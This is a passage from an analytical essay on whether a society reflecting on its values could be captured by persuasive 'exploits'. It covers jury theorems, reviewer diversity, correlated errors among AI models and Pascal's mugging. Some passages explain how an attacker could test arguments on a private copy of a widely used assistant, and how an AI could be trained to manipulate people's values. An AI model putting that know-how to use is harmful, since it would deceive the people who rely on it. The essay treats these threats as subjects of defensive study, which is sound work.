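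The same arithmetic makes a majority vote less reliable than a single member when each member is more likely to be wrong than right. If an exploit lowers each person's chance of being right to 40%, a majority of the 101 is right only about 2% of the time, so they would do much better to accept the answer of one member picked at random.

An exploit would also make the votes less independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that people who vote in secret and have never met can still make the same mistakes because their votes have common causes. They may have heard the same dishonest witness, or learned to think about the problem in the same language and with the same methods. A persuasive argument that everyone has read is another common cause.

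Suppose that each voter has a 62.5% chance of being right on 90% of questions, but an exploit lowers it to 37.5% on the other 10%. Voters are still right 60% of the time on average. But a majority vote of 101 of them is right about 90% of the time instead of 98%, and a million voters would do no better than 90%, because they would almost always get the exploited questions wrong. Measuring how often individuals are right would not distinguish this population from Condorcet's.

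The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a version of the theorem for cases like this. Larger groups still do better, but their accuracy levels off at the share of questions on which the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the share on which the circumstances favour neither side. The theorem also requires a correct answer that does not depend on the vote. Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have such an answer, and if these questions don't, it is hard to say what a majority would be getting wrong.

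### Twenty reviewers

Voting is a crude way to judge an argument, since one person who finds a mistake can sometimes convince everyone else. Suppose 20 reviewers read every argument, and each has an independent 30% chance of recognizing a false one. If a single objection is enough to reject an argument, a false one survives with probability 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%. On average, about 800 of every million false arguments would survive, compared with fewer than one if there were 40 reviewers.

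If 1% of the false arguments fall in a blind spot that all the reviewers share, the reviewers approve all 10,000 of those and about 800 of the others. The total is about 10,800, or 1.08% of the false arguments, and 93% of these approved arguments come from the blind spot. Doubling the number of reviewers would stop nearly all of the 800 but none of the 10,000.

Different reviewers could help a great deal. If a second group of 20 also had a blind spot of 1%, unrelated to the first group's, only about 116 of the million false arguments would get past both groups. About 5,000 would if half of each group's blind spot overlapped with the other's.

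This calculation assumes that everyone accepts an objection once someone raises it. On moral questions they may not, because the two groups can disagree about what counts as a mistake. The second group then protects the first only if the first takes the objection seriously without being able to see why it is a strong one.

### Does diversity beat ability?

The economists Lu Hong and Scott Page gave a well-known argument for diversity in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In their model, simulated agents search for the highest number on a ring of 2,000 random numbers. Each agent has three fixed distances, such as 2, 5 and 11 places. It checks the numbers at those distances ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher one, and stops when none of the three is higher. A teammate then continues from there. Randomly chosen teams did better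 than teams of the agents that performed best alone, because the best agents tended to use similar distances and so got stuck in the same places.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson called the arguments behind this result "fundamentally flawed". In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, she objects to the theorem that Hong and Page offered alongside their simulation, because she thinks the theorem adds little to its own assumptions. One of those assumptions is that wherever a team gets stuck short of the best answer, some agent in the pool can find an improvement, which amounts to assuming that the population has no shared blind spot.

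The simulation's results also depend on how the numbers are arranged. On a ring of random numbers, success in one search barely predicts success in the next, so "ability" is mostly luck. When neighbouring numbers are similar, as nearby solutions to real problems often are, teams of the best agents can do better. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* repeated and analysed Hong and Page's work and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models are not reliable evidence of when it does. The models still illustrate why a panel of the most successful experts might share a weakness, especially if they all succeeded by the same method.

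### Who hears what, and when

A varied population can lose its variety if everyone hears the same thing at the same time. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this in 2007 with a model in which scientists choose between two treatments. They know how well the old one works. The new one is slightly better, but they have to find that out by using it. Each scientist uses whichever treatment currently seems better and shares the results with certain colleagues.

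If all the scientists share their results, a few unlucky early trials can lead everyone to abandon the new treatment, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If each scientist hears from only two neighbours, those results spread slowly, and someone is likely to keep testing long enough to discover that the new treatment is better. In Zollman's simulations, these sparsely connected communities took longer to agree but were more often right.

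Zollman later used stomach ulcers as a real example. In 1954, the American doctor E. D. Palmer examined stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria. Most researchers then dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The bacteria were there, but Palmer's staining method did not show them well. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize for it.

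Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that sparse communication helps only when the community is small, each trial provides little evidence, and the treatments are nearly equal. When the problem is easier, well-connected scientists are about as likely to be right as sparsely connected ones, and they reach the answer sooner. Questions about values could well be hard in this way, since decisive evidence is rare. But the isolated scientists in Zollman's model recover because their experiments keep producing new results. An isolated group of philosophers would have to find its own reasons to keep working on an unpopular view.

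Experiments on simple estimates have also produced conflicting results about whether people should see one another's answers. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich for facts such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. The students gave five estimates for each question and earned money for accurate ones. Between estimates, some saw their group's average answer, some saw every answer, and some saw nothing. Those who saw other people's answers gave more similar estimates and became more confident, but their groups did not become clearly more accurate.

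For example, if the true figure is 100 and two people guess 80 and 140, their average of 110 is off by 10. If they see each other's guesses and both switch to 110, each person is closer to the truth, but the average is still off by 10. An observer might nevertheless trust them more than before because they now agree.

*Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) found that seeing other people's answers can also help. More than 1,300 people estimated things such as the number of calories in a plate of food, most of them in networks of 40. After people saw their contacts' answers, group estimates became more accurate in networks where everyone had the same number of contacts, but tended to become less accurate in networks where one person was in contact with everybody.

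The equal networks improved because people whose first guess was good changed it less than people whose first guess was bad, which moved the group towards the truth. But people convinced by an exploit would be confident and wrong, so they would change their minds less than the doubters, and an equal network could then move the group away from the truth.

In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four datasets covering 2,885 people and found that the effect of a network's shape depends on how people's first guesses are spread around the truth. A society that wanted to protect itself could have people record their judgements before hearing anyone else's, as deliberative polls do. This would preserve evidence of who disagreed at the start, but it would not create disagreement among people who share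 a blind spot.

### More ways in

A varied population also gives a manipulator more targets. Suppose someone searching for exploits has a 10% chance of finding one that works on any given group. If a population contains ten groups that judge arguments in unrelated ways, the chance of finding an exploit for at least one of them is about 65%, compared with 10% for a uniform population.

| Groups the searcher needs | Chance with a uniform population | Chance with ten different groups |
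|---|---|---|
| Any one | 10% | 65% |
| At least six of the ten | 10% | About 1 in 6,800 |
| All ten | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |

Diversity is therefore excellent protection for a society that decides by majority. It makes things worse when any one group can take an irreversible step alone, such as launching spacecraft to claim distant stars. Requiring all ten groups to agree would prevent this, but it would also let one captured group block everyone else.

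The protection also depends on exploits being hard to find. If the searcher had an independent 90% chance of winning over each of the ten groups, it would have a 99.8% chance of winning over at least six, compared with 90% for a uniform population. As in Condorcet's theorem, having more groups helps when each is more likely to be right than wrong, and hurts when each is more likely to be wrong.

A searcher could use different arguments for the same conclusion on different groups, such as a calculation for economists and an argument from scripture for a religious community. When people who reason so differently agree, observers normally take it as strong evidence, because they would not expect them all to make the same mistake. Exploits tailored to each group would produce the same agreement even if the conclusion were false. AI systems could make such arguments easy to produce, although in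 the largest experiments so far, using personal information to tailor arguments has added little to their persuasiveness.

A manipulator could also exploit the differences between groups. In Scott Alexander's short story *Sort by Controversial* (2018), programmers train an AI system to write controversial statements. It produces "scissor statements", which seem obviously true to some people and obviously false to others, so each side thinks the other must be stupid or wicked. The programmers quarrel over one of them, and their company falls apart.

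The story is a thought experiment, and nobody has shown that a single sentence can do this. Real political divisions usually take years of repetition and depend on loyalties and interests as well as arguments. But the story describes a danger that the calculation about reviewers leaves out. A scissor statement would destroy the trust that leads one group to listen when another says it has found a mistake, rather than make the whole population believe something false. Having different blind spots would then protect neither group.

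### When the reviewers are AI systems

People increasingly use AI systems to help check arguments. Most measurements suggest that different systems' mistakes are substantially correlated, so using several of them probably protects less against a shared blind spot than recruiting reviewers from several groups would.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, so the blind spot they share may be shrinking while accounting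 for more of the remaining mistakes.

The tendency is stronger in some subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but a vote could not identify which one.

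If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ*, averaging their answers is about as good as averaging those of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. However large *n* becomes, this number never exceeds 1/*ρ*. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1, who are equivalent to about ten independent voters. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough estimates of unknown quantities, and the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59. At that correlation, 30 answers are equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones.

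*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the errors of three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. This figure probably overstates how many mistaken beliefs the models share. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) from the forecast. Two models that gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors on this measure, although their forecasts might only reflect uncertainty.

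Some comparisons find less similarity. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of eight models had an average correlation of 0.90 across 62 tasks, but the correlation between Claude's and Gemini's was only 0.12. How alike two systems are evidently depends on the task and the versions, and the developer's name is a poor guide. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a checker from a different model family shared no fewer errors with the original judge. Pairing a model that was reluctant to give verdicts with one that gave them readily worked better.

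Chen (2026) proved in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that correlations between pairs of models cannot measure a blind spot shared by all of them. Suppose three models each answer four questions and get two wrong. Model A misses questions 1 and 2, B misses 1 and 3, and C misses 1 and 4, so all three miss question 1. If C had missed 2 and 3 instead, no question would have been missed by all three. Yet in both cases, each pair of models has exactly one miss in common.

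Chen therefore counted the questions that every model failed. On a mathematics test given to 67 models, there were 17 such problems out of 330 (5.2%), about two and a half times as many as the correlations between pairs of models predicted. The count is small and could include problems with wrong answer keys. The models may also have failed for different reasons, in which case comparing their answers would at least have revealed that something was wrong.

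Multiple-choice tests can hide a shared blind spot, because with only a few options, some model will often pick the right one by luck. When dozens of models answered 79 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model got each question right. After Chen removed the options, there were 10 that no model got right. People weighing an argument about values don't have a list of options that is sure to include the right answer.

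AI systems may also suggest similar ideas, which would narrow the range of objections people think of. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most answers compared it to a river. Across 100 open-ended requests, answers from different models averaged 71% to 82% similarity on a measure of meaning. But *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) shows that two answers to the same request can score above 80% while expressing different ideas. It also found that the models produced many rarer metaphors and that suitable prompts made answers more varied. It is still unclear whether the models' ideas are as similar as the first results suggested.

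### If everyone used similar assistants

The effect of AI reviewers on a population depends on whether they replace human reviewers or join them. In the earlier example of a million false arguments and 20 people with a blind spot of 1%, suppose that everyone's AI assistants miss the same 5% of false arguments and catch the rest. The 5% is only an illustration, since failing a mathematics problem is not the same as missing an exploit.

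| Who checks | False arguments that survive |
|---|---|
| 20 people | 10,800 |
| AI assistants only | 50,000 |
| Both, with unrelated blind spots | 540 |
| Both, if the assistants also miss everything in the people's blind spot | 10,000 |

Assistants that miss more than people do can still be very useful if they miss different things and people keep checking for themselves. But if the assistants learned their blind spots from people, they add almost nothing where people most need help. This is a serious possibility because language models learn largely from human writing. Spiro found that the models were overconfident about the same subjects as human forecasters were before ChatGPT, but the comparison covered only five broad subjects and the match could be a coincidence.

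Human judgement does not yet seem to have merged with the models', at least among experts. Spiro looked at 179 questions open on the forecasting site Metaculus both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and found no clear sign that the models had pulled the human forecasts towards their own. But the test was too weak to detect a modest effect, and these forecasters had little reason to defer to the models, which were considerably less accurate. People with less experience might defer more, as might people using the much stronger systems of late 2026.

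Similar assistants would also make an attacker's work easier. An attacker who wants to fool 20 independent reviewers has to guess how each one thinks, and a failed attempt may put them on guard. If all 20 rely on the same publicly available assistant, the attacker can test thousands of arguments on a private copy and release only one that it accepts. A society could make this harder by preventing attackers from testing arguments on some of its reviewers, human or AI, and by choosing those reviewers because they catch mistakes that others miss.

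## How could anyone tell an exploit from a good argument?

Choosing reviewers for the mistakes they catch requires some way to recognise a mistake. This was easy in the gull experiments, because a chick that prefers a painted rod to its parent's beak is wrong about which one brings food, however strong its preference. When an argument changes what a person cares about, there may be no comparable test. If a book persuades a woman that the suffering of animals matters as much as the suffering of people, her friends might think it misled her, while she thinks it taught her something. They could agree on every fact about the book, the animals and her brain, and still disagree about who is right.

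### What would a mistake about values be?

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Joe Carlsmith's *The despair of normative realism bot* describes a strong form of this view, on which moral truths are extra facts "over and above" the natural world that science describes. For a realist, a population captured by an exploit would usually have come to believe something false. But if moral facts make no difference to anything scientists can measure, no experiment will reveal the mistake. Realists have to rely on intuition and argument, which are also what an exploit would work on.

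Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths of this kind. On the simplest version of their view, people can be wrong about the facts, or about how to get what they want, but not about what to want. Someone who drinks a glass of petrol because he thinks it is gin has made a mistake, but on this view someone who joins a cult after hearing only true statements has just changed his values.

Many anti-realists find that hard to accept, so they say that what is valuable for a person is what they would value under better conditions, such as knowing all the relevant facts and having thought about them carefully. An exploit would then be an argument that moves people away from the values they would reach by ideal reflection. This restores the difference between learning something and falling for something, as long as there is a fact about where ideal reflection would lead.

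### Values outside their familiar range

Wei Dai compared human values to machine-learning systems that fail on unfamiliar inputs. Dai thinks people's values probably make sense only in a small region of possible situations and produce more or less random answers outside it.

One of Dai's examples is a computer game that has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. The player has to decide whether it is wrong to switch the game off, and whether it matters if the game is saved first but never resumed, or if an identical copy is running on the same machine. People formed their moral feelings around humans and animals, which nobody can save or copy. Leaving the game on forever might also be wrong, since it could use up resources that would do more good elsewhere.

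A reader objected that a value system can't be wrong by its own standards, so if someone's values give a strange answer about the game, that is what the person values. Dai replied that a value someone learned in childhood, or can support with a deep philosophical argument, seems less arbitrary than one that appeared when a cosmic ray hit the person's brain. Random answers about alien situations seem more like the value produced by the cosmic ray. The distinction is plausible, but it offers little protection from exploits, because an exploit would come with what looked like a deep philosophical argument.

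Another reader trusted instinct more than reasoning, arguing that if a grand theory predicts that killing a whole class of people will bring a golden age, the gut feeling that this is wrong is what keeps people safe. Dai prefers to use instinct and reasoning to check each other, and to treat confusion as the warning sign when they disagree. The check fails if both are wrong in the same direction, or if someone is so confident in one that they override the other. Dai suggests that human persuaders may already have got past this check in Nazism and cults.

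Dai also argues that attackers have an advantage. A manipulator can easily tell whether an attempt worked by checking whether the target has accepted the new values, and so can train an AI system to manipulate people. Someone building a defence has no such measure, because it is unclear how to separate manipulation from useful discussion. A person could cut off all outside contact, but would then lose the conversations that help people improve their moral views. People who think their values are simple and settled would lose much less this way than people who are still unsure, so Dai expects people with simple values to win such contests.

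### Judging philosophical reasoning

Dai attributes much of the difficulty to a gap in our understanding of philosophy. Mathematicians can explain what makes something a proof, but nobody has a comparable account of what makes philosophical reasoning good. The search for one is part of *metaphilosophy*.

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai describes philosophy as an endless debate. A proof can end a dispute in mathematics, but philosophers keep adding arguments and replies, and perhaps no fixed number of rounds would settle a question. Dai compares this to a computer that may revise its answer as often as it likes. The computer solves a problem if it eventually stops revising and its last answer is correct, but someone watching it never knows whether the current answer is the last one.

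The essay divides philosophical reasoning into three activities: proposing arguments, evaluating them, and gradually changing how one does both. An engineer might train a program to imitate how people evaluate arguments, then search for the arguments it rates highest. Such a search could easily turn up exploits, even if the engineer only wanted the truth. Dai sees no reason to be confident that leaving out the other two activities would be safe, but they are much harder to imitate, because there are few examples of new arguments to learn from and nobody can observe the changes in a philosopher's mind. Dai was still discussing whether people must solve metaphilosophy before trusting AI systems with such questions in a later interview with Forethought.

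Some philosophers think their subject is less unusual than this. According to *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, Williamson regards philosophy as a science like mathematics, though not a natural science. If so, people might be able to borrow standards from other sciences. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog explains Carl Shulman's proposal for doing this. Developers would build several AI systems that reason differently. One might give more weight to intuition, and another to simplicity. Developers would find out which system does best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts, and then ask that system about philosophy.

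The plan assumes that good reasoning is the same in both places. Bentham's Bulldog admits that it may not be, and that reaching the right moral view may depend on starting from the right intuitions. Simplicity is a good guide in physics if the laws of physics are simple. An anti-realist has no reason to expect the same of values, because on that view there is no independent truth about them that could be simple or complicated. Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions at about 60%. Another Forethought interview discusses whether people could tell that an AI system was better at philosophy than any human, since they would have to evaluate work beyond their own ability.

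### Reasonable ways of reflecting that disagree

Carlsmith examines the proposal that people should value whatever they would value after ideal reflection, and finds it hard to say what "ideal" means. Suppose a novel with no false statements or logical errors regularly turns altruists into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do this to her. If ideal reflection includes reading the novel, her real values may be egoistic. Otherwise, the novel is a kind of brainwashing. In either case, she would say after reading it that it had opened her eyes, so her saying so wouldn't show whether she had been enlightened or brainwashed.

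The most popular requirement for ideal reflection is full information. A being with full information would need a far larger mind than any human's, so Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with complicated patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. It can only explain the appeal by saying that the patterns are a bit like happiness, though it doesn't think they are conscious. The ordinary Carlsmith finds a world full of happy puppies more tempting, but the being calls that a terrible mistake. The being may have seen something precious that he can't see, or its values may no longer have anything to do with his.

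More facts might not settle the matter even for the larger mind. If it has two desires that conflict, knowing everything about the world won't be enough for it to decide which to give up. Its final values could also depend on the order in which it read books or had experiences, even if it eventually read and experienced them all.

Another option is to let people reflect in whatever way they now think best. But people can be as torn about how to reflect as about anything else, and someone might choose a method that leads to an exploit. Telling them to use the method they would choose after ideal reflection is circular. It also rules out very little, because a skilled brainwasher could convince people that the brainwashing had been the ideal way to reflect.

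Carlsmith still rules out some conclusions. Hardly any plausible version of him would want to torture cats or eat as many bricks as possible, so he can be fairly sure that an argument for doing either would lead him wrong. This gives anti-realists a partial standard by which they can call a conclusion a mistake if nearly every reasonable way of reflecting would lead them to reject it.

The standard doesn't settle whether an argument is an exploit when reasonable ways of reflecting lead to different conclusions, as they might about the creatures in the computer game. Carlsmith thinks people then have to choose whom to trust, and that in choosing they partly create their values instead of discovering them. If that is right, there may be no fact about whether some arguments are exploits until people choose.

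### Pascal's mugging

The difficulty is easier to see in Pascal's mugging, a problem philosophers have argued about for almost two decades. Yudkowsky named it in the 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging*, and Bostrom (2009) turned it into a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. The problem concerns *expected value*, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

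A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to repay him tomorrow with interest. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the man will keep his word, so the mugger offers him 20,000 livres. At those odds the expected repayment would be 20 livres, twice what the wallet holds. Pascal sensibly refuses because he thinks the mugger is much less likely to repay 20,000 livres than 100.

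The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers extra days of happy life. Pascal values happy days without limit, and 2,000 are worth exactly twice as much to him as 1,000. He values his wallet at one happy day. He thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶) chance that the mugger has these powers and will use them to keep any promise, however generous.

| Happy days promised | Expected days gained | After subtracting the wallet |
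|---|---|---|
| 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) | 10¹⁶ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) | 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 | 99 |

The mugger makes the second offer. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

There is a good case that the mugger's argument is an exploit. The mugger asked for a probability before he named an amount. Pascal had already noticed that bigger promises are harder to believe, but he agreed to a single probability for promises of any size. If he had instead never given more than a 1 in 2*N* chance to receiving *N* days, his expected gain would never have exceeded half a day, and he would have kept his wallet. The mugger also drew Pascal's attention to one unlikely story out of many. Some other stranger might have magical powers and reward Pascal for refusing, and if that is equally likely, the two possibilities cancel out.

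On this view, the promised number of days works like the red colour of the rod. The mugger can freely increase the number, and a person who simply multiplies value by probability responds more and more strongly, even when it is far larger than any number that has ever been informative about a real offer.

However, these replies work only under strict conditions. Pascal's confidence has to fall at least as fast as the promise grows. If it started at 10⁻¹⁶ for one day and fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of days, any promise above 10³² days would still be worth more than the wallet. The mugger's story and its opposite also have to cancel almost exactly. His word is at least slight evidence for his story, and if the opposite story were only 10% less likely, the 10⁻¹⁷ difference in probability would make the offer of 10¹⁸ days worth 10 days.

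The problem also arises without magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a quiet pub asks for a pint. The argument relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic, though tiny, probabilities that an everyday action could affect it.

A chain of trades leads to a similar conclusion without a mugger. Someone who is certain to get one happy day is offered ten times as many days in return for reducing the chance of getting them by a hundredth, from 100% to 99%. That seems a good trade, and so does each later one on the same terms. After 3,666 such trades, the person has a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of 10³⁶⁶⁶ happy days. Anyone who would rather have the certain day must either refuse one of the trades or prefer every prospect to the one before it without preferring the last to the first. Capping how valuable a life can be avoids the mugging, but only because a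 person near the cap refuses a trade.

On this second view, the mugger has found a real conflict among principles that many people accept, and anyone who keeps their wallet still has to say which principle to give up.

Branwen (2009), in *Notes on Pascal's mugging*, separates a flaw in how the victim forms beliefs from the question of how to treat small chances of enormous rewards. This seems the best way to look at it. The mugger tricked Pascal into giving one probability for every promise, and a more careful Pascal could avoid that. The question about small chances remains, however they arise. Deciding whether that part of the argument is an exploit requires already knowing whether people should pursue small chances of enormous rewards, which is what the argument is about.

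Yudkowsky had no satisfactory solution in 2007 either. He relied on an inner sense that paying was wrong but couldn't turn it into a rule. That sense may be good judgement that nobody has yet put into words, or it may be the reluctance people feel towards any unfamiliar conclusion, even a true one.

### Refusing to be persuaded

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), Scott Alexander defends a policy of not changing one's mind or behaviour merely because one can't refute an argument. He has never heard a coherent argument against Pascal's mugging, but he has also never met anyone who fully lives by it, and he thinks people are right not to.

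Alexander learned the policy from books of false history. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which rewrites the history of the ancient world, and thought it was obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which were so convincing that he felt stupid for having believed the book. The replies to the rebuttals seemed just as good, and he kept changing his mind for several more rounds. He stopped after reading other eccentric authors. Each had seemingly unanswerable evidence, but they contradicted one another about the origin of the story of Noah's flood, so at least some of them had to be wrong. He decided that his own judgement was useless in this field and that he would believe the professors.

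He justifies the policy with probability theory. Suppose a strange theory has a 1% chance of being true, and a skilled author could make it sound convincing 90% of the time whether or not it is true. A reader who finds it convincing should still give it a 1% chance. If true theories still sounded convincing 90% of the time but false ones only 9%, a reader who found the theory convincing should raise that estimate to about 9%. The policy therefore makes sense when a person can't tell good arguments from bad. Alexander follows it mainly for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, but he believes most people should follow it far more widely.

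Clever people may be slow to learn the policy. Alexander speculates that an engineer who has never met an argument beyond his skill has had no chance to become wary of arguments, which might help explain why a surprising number of terrorists were engineers. If he is right, the same would apply to the participants in a long reflection, who would be used to trusting their own reasoning.

A law student who read the essay offered a case in which refusing to be persuaded seems to have worked. While researching the history of eugenics, the student found that nearly everyone involved, including the judges, had convincing arguments for compulsory sterilisation. The US Supreme Court upheld it in *Buck v. Bell*, with only Justice Pierce Butler dissenting. He wrote no opinion, so nobody knows whether he had a better argument, was following his Catholic faith, or was just stubborn.

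But the policy also blocks good arguments. An eighteenth-century slave owner who refused to be talked into strange beliefs would have kept his slaves, however well an abolitionist argued. What sounds strange depends on where a person grew up, and Alexander notes that in some circles it is strange to say that astrology doesn't work. Because the policy protects whatever people already believe, in a long reflection it would preserve their moral errors along with their moral knowledge. Forethought raises a similar concern about AI systems, that rejecting moral conclusions because they look weird to humans could lock in something mediocre.

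Alexander accepts this drawback and is glad that some people never adopt the policy. They are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but only they can discover that something basic is wrong and make others willing to consider it. This division of labour has worked well in medicine, where doctors ignore exciting new studies until reviewers have combined many of them. Medical reviewers can count how many patients recover, but people reviewing a new moral idea would have no similar measure to help them decide whether its few believers had discovered something or been fooled.

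### Four possible tests

Without a direct way to recognise exploits, people might look for signs of them. Four signs seem promising, but each can appear in a good argument and be missing from a bad one.

**The belief depends on the order of presentation.** If people who hear argument A before argument B end up disagreeing with people who hear B first, at least one group has probably gone wrong, but the test doesn't show which. A man might reject slavery if he hears former slaves describe their lives before he hears an economic defence of slavery, but excuse it if he hears the economic defence first. This wouldn't make the former slaves' case an exploit. Order also affects the moral judgements of trained philosophers, so the test would cast doubt on many ordinary beliefs. It would also miss an argument that misleads by leaving something out, because changing the order doesn't supply the missing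 point.

**One possible sign of an exploit is that readers stop believing the conclusion once they learn how someone found the argument.** A reader who learns that a program tried a million arguments and picked the most convincing has good reason to trust the chosen argument less. But a sound argument can have a suspicious origin, as when a lawyer who would have defended any client defends an innocent one. A sincere philosopher who spends years building a theory around a mistake can also produce an exploit.

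This test may remove too much when applied to values. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss arguments that natural selection has shaped some of our values in a way that discredits them. For example, parents love their children partly because that love helped their ancestors' genes to spread. A moral realist has to worry about this, because selection for having descendants would lead to the moral truth only by luck or by some indirect route. An anti-realist can say that a value's origin matters only if the person who holds the value thinks it does. Someone who learns that she took up a cause to impress a friend may drop it, but few parents would stop loving their children after learning how that love evolved.

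**Equally good arguments for the opposite conclusion also convince the reader.** Alexander stopped believing Velikovsky this way. This is probably the most useful of the four tests because anyone can try it. A reader can ask an AI system for the best case against a conclusion, or for the same style of argument in favour of a rival one. In experiments, GPT-4o argued for and against conspiracy theories with about equal success, which is a reason to be wary of the listeners' judgement.

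Hard questions also fail the test, because they can have convincing arguments on both sides. In a close trial, the prosecution and the defence may both be convincing, though one of them is right and neither is cheating. Shulman has suggested a related sign of an exploit, that the method of persuasion would have worked whatever its message. Carlsmith replies that people come to love their home town in much the same way, and would have loved a different one if they had grown up there. The test could also miss an exploit that works for only one conclusion, because a search for arguments for the opposite conclusion would find nothing as convincing.

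**Independent groups do not reach the same conclusion.** Bentham's Bulldog argues that similar answers from very different methods are evidence that the methods are finding the truth. That is reasonable, but a lack of agreement is much weaker evidence of a mistake. Slavery was common in the ancient world and very few writers called for its abolition, so an ancient reader who waited for other societies to agree would have rejected a good argument against it. Agreement can also mislead if the groups share a blind spot, or if someone has designed a separate exploit for each of them.

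Using several tests together would help. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 convincing moral arguments are exploits, and that each test flags 80% of the exploits and 20% of the good arguments. One test would flag 40 exploits and 190 good arguments, so more than four in five of its warnings would be false. If three tests made their mistakes independently, all three would flag about 26 exploits and 8 good arguments. Most of those warnings would be correct, but requiring all three to agree would miss nearly half of the exploits.

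The 80% and 20% are invented, and nobody can replace them with measured figures for arguments about values. To measure how often a test catches exploits, researchers would need a set of moral arguments already sorted into exploits and good arguments. They could measure the rates on arguments about history or mathematics, where someone knows the answers, but they would then have to assume, as Shulman's plan does, that what works on those questions also works on values.

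## Does a longer reflection make capture more or less likely?

If nobody can reliably recognise an exploit, a society that argues about its values for thousands of years will probably fall for some, though it may also recover from them. More time gives it more chances to do both, so the effect of a longer reflection depends on how often each happens.

### A model of capture and recovery

Suppose a society is either free or captured. Each year, a free society has a chance *a* of falling for an exploit, and a captured one has a chance *b* of finding its mistake and recovering. Nobody knows the real values of *a* and *b*, so the figures below are invented.

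If nobody ever recovers, *b* is 0 and the chance of capture within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*. When *a* is 0.001, the chance is about 63% over 1,000 years. If *b* is 0.02 instead, a capture lasts 50 years on average, and in the long run the society spends *a*/(*a* + *b*) of its time captured, or about 4.8%.

The table shows the chance that a society which starts out free is captured when its reflection ends.

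| Length of reflection | No recovery | *b* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 100 years | 9.5% | 4.2% |
| 1,000 years | 63% | 4.8% |
| 10,000 years | More than 99.99% | 4.8% |

Extra time doesn't help in either column because this society started with no mistakes to correct, but real societies probably start with some. *Quotes about the long reflection* includes MacAskill's argument that people today probably hold some moral views that future generations will see as a travesty. The arithmetic is the same whether or not such a mistake came from an exploit. A society that starts out captured stays captured if *b* is 0. If *b* is 0.02, its chance of being captured falls to 16% after a century and 4.8% after a thousand years.

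More time therefore helps only if people can undo their mistakes and their society's chance of starting out wrong is higher than *a*/(*a* + *b*).

Some exploits may be much harder to escape than others. Suppose 1 capture in 100 is one of Forethought's "epistemic black holes", from which no one recovers, and *b* is 0.02 for the rest. The chance of permanent capture is then about 1% within 1,000 years, 9% within 10,000 and 61% within 100,000. Permanent capture is nearly certain within a million years. A reflection of a few centuries could therefore be safer than a much longer one, even though people recover from almost every exploit.

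A captured society might also take an irreversible step before it recovers, especially if the exploit convinces it that it must act quickly. Suppose that each year it has a 2% chance of taking such a step and a 2% chance of recovering. About half of all captures then become permanent, and the chance of a permanent capture within 1,000 years is about 38%.

The model also treats *a* and *b* as constant, and they probably wouldn't be. People might learn from past captures. If *a* started at 0.001 and fell by 1% of its value each year, the chance of ever being captured would stay below 10%, even with no recovery. *The Long (Self-)Correction* similarly argues that humans need a long process to fix their own flaws before they build extremely powerful technologies. One of those flaws is that people don't realise how bad they are at philosophy. The essay acknowledges that the process might fail.

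Anyone searching for exploits would also get better at finding them. If *a* doubled every century and nobody recovered, the chance of capture within 500 years would be about 96% instead of 39%.

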